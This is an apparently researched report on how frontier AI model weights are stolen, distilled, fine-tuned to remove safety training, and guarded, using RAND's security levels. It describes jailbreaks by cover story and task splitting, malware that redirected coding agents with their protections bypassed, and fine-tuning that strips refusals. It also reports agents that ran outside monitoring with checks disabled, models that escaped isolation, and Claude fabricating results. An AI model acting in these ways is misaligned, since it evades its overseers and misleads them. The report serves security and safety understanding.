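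It is much harder to say how far distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. The agencies called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build them. When American officials made a similar accusation about Moonshot's new Kimi K3 in July, outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Moonshot could have both distilled and innovated, and nobody has publicly measured how much worse K3 would be without the outputs of American models.

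DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is also incomplete. The agencies say it leaves out the cost of distilled data, and DeepSeek itself stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took comfort from this. Chan quotes him as saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." That is true of a company that only imitates, but a company can also start with distilled answers and then improve its model by other means, such as training it on problems with checkable solutions.

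Stolen weights would make distillation much more effective. A thief could ask unlimited questions without the risk of losing an account, and could read all the reasoning that the developer hides. The thief could also record the probability that the model gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone. If American companies block distillation through their public services, stealing the weights will become more attractive. Yusuf Mahmood told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that China's methods were likely to escalate and could eventually involve substantial support from its security services.

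The table sets out these cases by the same five facts as the weapons.

| Model or software | What the new holder had | What it did | Time taken | Compared with the original | Used against the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | The full weights | Ran and fine-tuned it | Days | The same model | No known case |
| Miqu (Mistral) | Compressed weights of an old model | Ran and fine-tuned it | Days | Slightly less accurate | No known case |
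| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Source code without a model | Rewrote the core as Claw-Code | One night | Partial copy; needs a model | As a free rival tool |
| Claude, GPT and others | Millions of answers, by American accounts | Trained rival models | Weeks to months of collecting | Some gap, size of contribution unknown | As commercial rivals |

### How fast a stolen model loses value

At the end of March 2026, Nolan described Claude Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's most powerful model. By mid-July, Fortune was comparing Chinese models with a newer Anthropic model, Fable. A thief who stole Opus 4.6 at the end of March would have had Anthropic's best model for less than four months.

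The price of using AI models also falls quickly. A stolen model gets cheaper to run only as chips and serving software improve, while everyone else can also switch to newer models that do similar work for less. In July 2026, according to Fortune, Moonshot's K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87, compared with $50 for Fable. Someone who kept using an old stolen model could soon pay more than everyone else for the same work.

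Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are catching up with the leading closed models. The best are Chinese and trail by some months. A thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best one anyone can download, and that advantage shrinks with each new open-weight release.

The gap between a stolen model and the free ones may be larger than test scores suggest. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot admitted users would find K3 noticeably worse to work with than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some critics suspected that Chinese developers were training their models to do well on popular tests. If so, a stolen model would stay ahead of the free ones for longer than the scores suggest.

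Chips also limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, but how much depends on the use. Offering the model to millions of customers would take a huge number of chips, and a business doing so openly would raise questions about where the model came from. Searching for software flaws takes far fewer. The single server in the example above could keep 80 agents searching around the clock.

A few months with a stolen model would be enough time to break into networks. WannaCry's makers used the EternalBlue exploit 28 days after it leaked. Nolan reports that Anthropic said its Opus models could find zero-day flaws by themselves, and a thief could use such flaws to get into networks at once. The access and any files taken from those networks would still be useful after the model was out of date and AI had become cheaper.

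A stolen model could also be useful for AI research before it became outdated. A company that stole a better model than its own could have it write code, propose experiments and produce training data for the company's next model, which would retain the benefit. Chips are a more serious obstacle here, because testing the ideas requires them too. A company short of chips would have to choose between running more agents and testing the agents' ideas.

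The most valuable time to steal a model is probably before its release. Days before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement of a model called Mythos, in which it warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The draft only described the model, but someone who had stolen the weights then would have had a larger lead over open-weight models than after release, and defenders could not yet have used Mythos to find and fix flaws before the thief exploited them.

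## How easily can a stolen model be given different goals?

A stolen model still has its safety training, which makes it refuse harmful requests. A thief can change the instructions that the agent scaffold gives the model, or change its weights through further training. New instructions take minutes to write, though the model may refuse to follow them. Retraining takes more skill, but in a large 2026 test it made all 21 open-weight models tested comply with harmful requests. Making a model reliably pursue a new goal is harder, because even narrow retraining can change its behaviour in unintended ways.

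### Turning an agent with instructions alone

A language model has no fixed job, so the same weights can look for software flaws for a bank or for criminals trying to rob it, depending on the instructions the scaffold gives. In two cases from 2025, hackers turned AI agents to their own purposes by supplying text, without changing any weights.

The first involved Nx, a free tool that programmers use to build and test software. It had about 4 million downloads a week, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). On August 26, 2025, hackers published versions of Nx that contained malware. The malware looked for the AI coding agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on programmers' computers and prompted them to find sensitive files, such as access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It started the agents with a setting that bypassed their built-in protections.

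The malicious versions were online for about five hours. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the next day that people had downloaded them hundreds of times. That count was probably too low, because BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI Tools to compromise NX developer package* reports that the attack affected about 1,400 developers. Two days after the attack began, the hackers used stolen credentials to make more than 5,500 private code repositories public.

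According to an assessment in the AI Incident Database, this was probably one of the first documented cases of malware using its victims' AI assistants. It is unclear how much of the theft depended on the agents, since an ordinary program can also search a disk for passwords. But with the agents, the hackers didn't have to specify in advance where every useful file might be. They also didn't need to own the agents to redirect them, just as someone can steer a drone they don't own with false navigation signals.

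*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a second, more ambitious case, in which a group that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group convinced Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Qasim (2025) reports that the hackers got into a small number of them.

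These figures come from Anthropic, which had the only full record of the campaign. The model's share of the work is also a poor measure of its share of the difficulty, because people still chose the targets and made the main decisions. But the group got a model with extensive safety training to attack real organisations just by giving it a cover story and dividing the operation into harmless-looking tasks.

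### What a developer can no longer do after a theft

Anthropic could see the campaign because every request ran on its own servers. It noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating, closing accounts, warning victims and informing the authorities. Another Anthropic report on misuse, in September 2026, covered more than 30 separately numbered groups, which shows that abuse had continued but that the company could still find some of it.

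The companies behind the agents in the Nx attack could also search their records for the hackers' prompt, train their models to refuse it and change the setting that bypassed the protections. A developer has none of these options when a thief runs a stolen copy on private servers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss for models that developers publish on purpose. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

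Developers also use separate programs to screen requests and answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these programs. That leaves only the model's safety training, and a thief can try any number of cover stories to get past it.

### How little retraining it takes to weaken safety training

A model learns most of what it knows during its first and longest stage of training, on an enormous amount of text. Safety training comes later, is much smaller, and mostly affects which abilities the model uses, so a model that refuses a request could often have answered it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

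Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers. Ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction, whereas safety training uses thousands or millions of examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the models' safety training, though less.

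GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, so the researchers used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. A company can inspect the data customers send to such a service, but it has no control over someone who holds the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a 2026 review, cites another early experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under $200.

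Newer models are not much harder to change. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, mostly forms of fine-tuning. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted only altered models that kept at least 90 percent of their original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies but has lost much of its ability is little use to an attacker.

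All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Most were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but the two larger models that the researchers tested separately were no safer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version under the same kind of tampering. The score measures whether a model gives harmful advice and makes it sound plausible, not whether the advice would work in practice.

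People already do this outside laboratories. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. The public tests don't include the leading closed models, because outsiders don't have their weights, but nothing in these results suggests that size or newer safety training would protect those models.

A thief might not need to retrain the model. OpenAI's researchers describe "helpful-only" versions of GPT-4o and o3 that the company keeps for experiments. These versions are meant to answer every request, so anyone who stole one would get most of the model's abilities without the refusals.

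### Does retraining make a model more capable?

OpenAI studied this question before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

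The model improved substantially on several biology tests, partly because it now answered questions it had previously refused. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about as well on average on four tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation.

The training hardly improved the model's hacking. It completed none of the exercises in simulated computer networks without hints, before or after the training. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level security puzzles. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches.

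According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold in both fields. OpenAI had an interest in that result because it was deciding whether to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly little training data and simple scaffolds, and that a determined attacker might do better. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

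The gpt-oss results suggest that retraining mainly gives an attacker access to what a model can already do. This is somewhat reassuring if the model is bad at hacking, but much less so if a stolen model can already find unknown software flaws, because the attacker would only need to remove its refusals.

### Can training make a model resist tampering?

Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a well-known method called TAR. The developer starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, and measures how far the attack succeeded. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. After many rounds of this, an attacker's fine-tuning should make little progress.

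Researchers usually measure resistance in training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands of steps or more. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences withstood only several hundred when other people tested them. Inventors tend to test a defence against the attacks it was designed for, but outsiders can try different ones.

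TAR also did poorly in TamperBench. It lowered the worst harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model only from 0.88 to 0.76, and it damaged the model too much for any company to sell. Even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 18 percent on the knowledge test, compared with 45 percent for the unprotected one. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

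Hossain and colleagues also adjusted two defences to work against a weak attack, in which only 2 percent of the training data was harmful. One cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, every protected model still scored at least 0.82. Such defences might therefore help a business that fine-tunes a model carelessly, but they would barely slow a thief who is trying to remove the safeguards.

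Another approach is to remove the dangerous ability itself, so that an attacker who gets past the model's refusals still can't use it. In November 2026, Proud and Fram tested this in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, such as programming in the language Perl. Their main model processed text through 36 layers in sequence. By editing a single layer, they could remove about half of its Perl ability without measurable harm to its other programming. Training the model on eight examples then restored at least half of what it had lost.

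Editing more layers did not solve the problem. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45 percent to 11 percent within six training steps, so it is hard to stop training at the right moment. Other runs damaged the model's skill in a neighbouring language before they removed enough Perl. None of the methods Proud and Fram tried was both selective and durable.

The researchers also trained models to refuse 159 geography questions. The models refused all of them, but when given a list of possible answers that included the right one, they picked it about 91 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the smaller model that wrote the lists already favoured the right answer to about 85 percent of the questions. The Perl result is more convincing because the researchers ran the programs to see whether they worked.

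All of this work used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a method that fails on a small model might conceivably work on a large one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's judgement that tamper-resistant training is promising but hard to make robust.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out from the start

It is easier to keep a model from learning something than to make it forget. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and left out text related to biological weapons. They searched every document for words from a list and sent those with at least two of the words to a small AI classifier, which decided whether the content was a concern. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main collection.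 The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but knew much less about the dangerous topics. They still did not catch up after the researchers fine-tuned them on the missing kind of material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the best safeguards that developers add after training.

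But ten thousand steps is not much work for an attacker. It took the researchers about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost around $140 to rent at $4 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training data would be a bigger obstacle than computing. The collection they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to get. That might stop a criminal group but not a state with its own weapons scientists.

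Filtering also failed when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, because the models could use it to answer questions about topics missing from their training data. An additional safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. An agent with a search tool can find such passages itself if the information is already public.

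OpenAI had less success with a milder filter. It removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Half the data may still be enough for a large model to learn the subject.

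Even a perfect filter would not stop a thief from changing a model's goals, because a model can lie to a user, follow a new owner's orders or attack a different country's computers without knowing any rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can learn from only a few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Models trained on text without toxic content did not consistently resist retraining better than others.

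Hacking knowledge is also hard to filter out, because defenders need much of it too. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would probably lose many of the programmers who pay for its model.

### ChatBIT and the Chinese military

The best-known case of a rival adapting an American model is ChatBIT. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama* (2024), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn on November 1, describes a paper from that June by six Chinese researchers at three institutions. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army. The researchers built ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

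The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. They wanted a tool that could gather and process intelligence and provide reliable information for operational decisions. They reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, according to EM360Tech's *chinese researchers used meta llama to develop ai model for military use* (2024).

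Meta replied that military use of Llama violated its terms and that the Chinese military had no permission to use its models. This had little practical effect, because Meta could not see who was running Llama or take it away from them. Meta also said that one outdated American model mattered little when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. That argument was more reasonable. GZERO Media notes that Meta had already released Llama 3.2 by the time the story appeared.

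It is unclear which Llama the researchers used. GZERO Media identifies it as Llama 2 but gives its release date as February 2023, when Meta announced the first Llama. Both generations included a 13-billion-parameter model. If the researchers used the first Llama, they may have used the leaked weights.

RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that Meta changed its policy later in November 2024 to let US government agencies use Llama. Both the United States and China could then adapt Llama models for military purposes, though only the United States had Meta's permission.

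ChatBIT is good evidence that military researchers can adapt a foreign model without its developer's help, though there is no public evidence that the Chinese military has used it in operations. ChatBIT was a chatbot that answered questions about military subjects, so the researchers mainly added knowledge and a style of answering. They did not show that they could give an agent a lasting goal of its own.

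The table compares the real cases by the same five facts as before.

| Model or agent | What the new user had | What it did | Time taken | Compared with the original | Used against the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q agents (Nx) | Malware on victims' computers | Had agents look for keys and passwords | About five hours online | Same agents, new instructions | Against the agents' users |
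| Claude Code (2025 campaign) | Accounts with Anthropic | Attacked about 30 organisations | Not public | Same agent, with a cover story | No known attack on Anthropic |
| Llama 13B (ChatBIT) | The full weights | Fine-tuned it for military use | At most 16 months from release to paper | More military knowledge, by its makers' account | No known case |

### What can go wrong for the new owner

Retraining can damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues optimized only for the most harmful answers, one Qwen model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59 percent to 18 percent. Their main results show that an attacker who checks for such damage can usually avoid it. But a short test may not detect the loss of a skill needed only in long operations.

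Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so the model seems to have learned something about the intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

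Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers instead of showing it examples.

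Their explanation is that a model's original training leaves it able to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. The easiest way for it to learn to give bad advice is to act more like a character who would give it, and such a character also behaves badly in other situations. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

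*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual patterns produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. A search of a million web documents for text that activated the same patterns found many stories about villains and domination.

A thief who wants a model to harm some people and serve others may struggle to confine the harm to the intended targets. A model trained to plant flaws in an enemy's software might also plant them in its new owner's software, or give the owner bad advice on other subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour caused by such narrow training is broad but uneven, so a model can behave well on one set of questions and badly on another. They tried several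 training schedules for one narrow task, and none clearly reduced misbehaviour elsewhere while teaching the task equally well.

The thief could probably repair much of the damage. In the OpenAI experiments, about 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. But the thief has to notice the problem first. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. A thief might easily miss these changes.

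A repurposed model can be unreliable even with its original weights. Anthropic noted that during the 2025 hacking campaign Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output. A thief who retrains a stolen model has to do the same checking without the developer's tests or the developer's knowledge of how the model usually fails, and can't rule out a trap the developer planted.

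A cautious thief would therefore change as little as possible, removing the refusals and assigning tasks through the scaffold. That would be enough for hacking or intelligence work in which people review the results. Letting the model act for weeks without supervision would be much riskier, because the thief would have to trust behaviour that even the model's developer could not guarantee.

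## How well are the weights of leading AI models guarded?

As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic can probably stop most criminals from stealing their model weights, but not a determined attack by a state such as China. Anthropic has acknowledged this in its safety reporting. Stronger protection would slow the companies' research, and governments have so far mostly let them choose how much to adopt.

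### Why weights at home are still exposed

Armies lose drones because they have to fly them over enemy territory. Weights can stay in guarded data centres in the developer's own country, so a foreign thief has to reach them there. But weights are useful only when loaded into the memory of a machine that runs the model, so a popular model's weights have to be loaded onto a great many machines.

The one-terabyte model in the earlier example fills most of an eight-chip server, and each server needs its own copy. A developer that ran the model for customers on 10,000 such servers would therefore have 10,000 copies of the weights in use. It would also have copies in storage, because developers save a model repeatedly during training in case of a crash.

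A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's own use, the public service, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from whichever setting is least guarded.

Restricting who can use a model does not always reduce the number of machines that hold its weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only because of the model's hacking ability. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the public model Fable 5 has the same weights but more filters on requests and answers. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

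### RAND's scale

For the 2024 RAND report, Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, sorted into nine groups, and found that attackers had used the vast majority of them against real organisations.

The experts then judged how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. They thought eight of the 38 routes were probably beyond criminals but within reach of states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them. These judgements are rough, because RAND summarised opinions instead of calculating averages, and the experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers, whose operations rarely become public.

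RAND's scale has five security levels, each of which corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, fairly regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
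| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

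SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much the attacking state wants the weights. SL4 should stop the kind of operation that leading state hackers can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is for the handful of operations that are the most capable states' top priorities. Stealing the weights of the world's best model could easily be one of these, in which case SL4 would not be enough. Even for SL5, RAND writes only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks.

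### Insiders, suppliers and break-ins

Many of the 38 routes, such as stolen passwords and outdated software, are familiar from ordinary hacking. Others bypass the computer defences through people, suppliers or buildings.

A spy agency can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own agent hired. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Peter Williams ran Trenchant during the three years he stole from it. At SL3, a developer gives few people access to the weights and makes them work through software that lets them use the model without copying the file. Some experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access, while others thought that limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

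A developer also depends on other companies' software, equipment and staff. The Nx malware spread through another company's product that programmers already trusted. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label training data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

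Anthropic stopped the unauthorised use of the key within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. But Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had apparently missed weeks of misuse. Anthropic might be better at detecting theft of the weights, which would look different from misuse of a key.

Physical attacks to steal model weights range from using a doctored device to an armed break-in or a military takeover of the building. The cheaper attacks are more worrying for most companies. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. A developer that rents space in other companies' data centres also has to rely on those companies' guards and staff checks.

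Strength in one area of security does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen by a bribed engineer or from a forgotten copy on a less protected server.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it.

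Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need to defend against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match their own warnings about AI.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint about the exact rating, because an outsider can't easily tell whether staff follow the access rules, and a company has good reasons to keep some of its defences secret. But an outsider can also miss weaknesses, so its true level of security could be lower than the assessments suggest.

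The objection hardly affects the main finding, because Anthropic had already reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on weight security, which ai.rud.is summarises. Anthropic designed its current protections, which it calls the ASL-3 standard, to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine several new zero-days as out of scope.

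ASL-3 and SL3 sound alike but are different standards. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including disgruntled employees, while Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes more sophisticated insiders. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy defined these as people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. On a broad reading, that definition could include some employees of the cloud companies that run the machines. The exclusion alone might put Anthropic slightly below SL3.

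Anthropic adds that no other leading developer could stop the excluded attackers either. This is an informed guess, because Anthropic has no more access to its competitors' systems than RAND had to Anthropic's. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned private details of the company's technology.

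The appendix lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, a rule that only approved programs can run, and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version. Hiding weaknesses from thieves makes sense, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

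Another incident in the August report suggests that some safeguards could work poorly. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran with their permission checks turned off and outside Anthropic's monitoring. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which a thief would avoid doing. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or every use of such machines.

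OpenAI's defences also failed in a public test. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into the company in September 2026. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). RAND recommends such programmes from SL2 upwards, so having one counts in OpenAI's favour. Breaking into one of a company's systems also falls far short of stealing a terabyte of weights. Still, a state can assign far more people to the job than Hacktron did.

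### Why the job is getting harder

Anthropic gives three reasons why guarding weights will get harder. Developers keep adding data centres from different providers, some with weaker security than others. AI is making attackers more capable faster than companies can improve their defences. And theft becomes more attractive as developers block distillation.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the second reason. In July 2026 the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, after removing the usual safeguards and giving the models internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets online. In the most serious case, an agent hid malware in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve its own change. The agent had picked the wrong project, but it was attempting one of the supply-chain attacks that RAND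 lists.

A developer may also have to guard the weights from the model itself. RAND's five classes of attacker include only people. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The models did not steal weights, but they were already inside the network that a thief would have to enter. Anthropic lists weight security among its defences against both thieves and models that act against their developer's wishes.

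The companies are at least hiring people who know how spies work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. It quotes the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, who says that states target big technology firms "in the same way" as they target countries. Companies like Strider profit from such fears, but RAND also wants security teams from SL4 upwards to include people who have dealt with intelligence agencies before.

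### What the developers have promised

Most leading developers have written policies that call for stronger security as their models' abilities become more dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

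Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide part recommends SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if the industry needs SL4 to be safe, anything less from Anthropic must be inadequate by its own standard. Anthropic's position makes more sense if a thief could take a similar model from a less careful competitor. But a better-protected company would still be harder to rob, so this would justify a lower level only if SL4 were very costly.

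Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels more directly. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that criticises developers' safety plans, one version of DeepMind's framework recommends protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the model's abilities. It recommends SL4 only for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement, and SL3 for slightly less capable ones. AI Lab Watch criticises the framework for lacking detail and DeepMind for repeatedly calling these levels recommendations.

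The companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary, and three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible in a fast-moving field and doesn't necessarily weaken a policy, but it means outsiders can't count on a promise still being in force when the company builds a model that would trigger it.

### What stronger security would cost

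Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models.

An interface that only passes text back and forth would affect researchers first. It would stop much of their work, because fine-tuning a model or studying its internal activity requires more than the model's answers. Engineers can build interfaces that allow particular experiments without letting anyone copy the weights, but they have to build and check each one. A researcher with a new idea may then wait days to run an experiment that used to take an afternoon.

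The public service is even harder to protect, because customers reach it over the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Under SL5, weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers, and RAND wants new hardware to protect them during that time. The hardware would be something like the sealed devices that banks use for encryption keys, which can use a key without revealing it. Some SL5 measures may take years to put in place, so a company that waits until its model needs them may start too late.

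Ordinary work would also become less convenient. At SL5, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. At SL4, RAND suggests vetting investors, occasionally testing employees' integrity and putting preventing leaks ahead of the organisation's other goals. The last is probably the hardest for a company whose value depends on releasing the next model before its competitors do.

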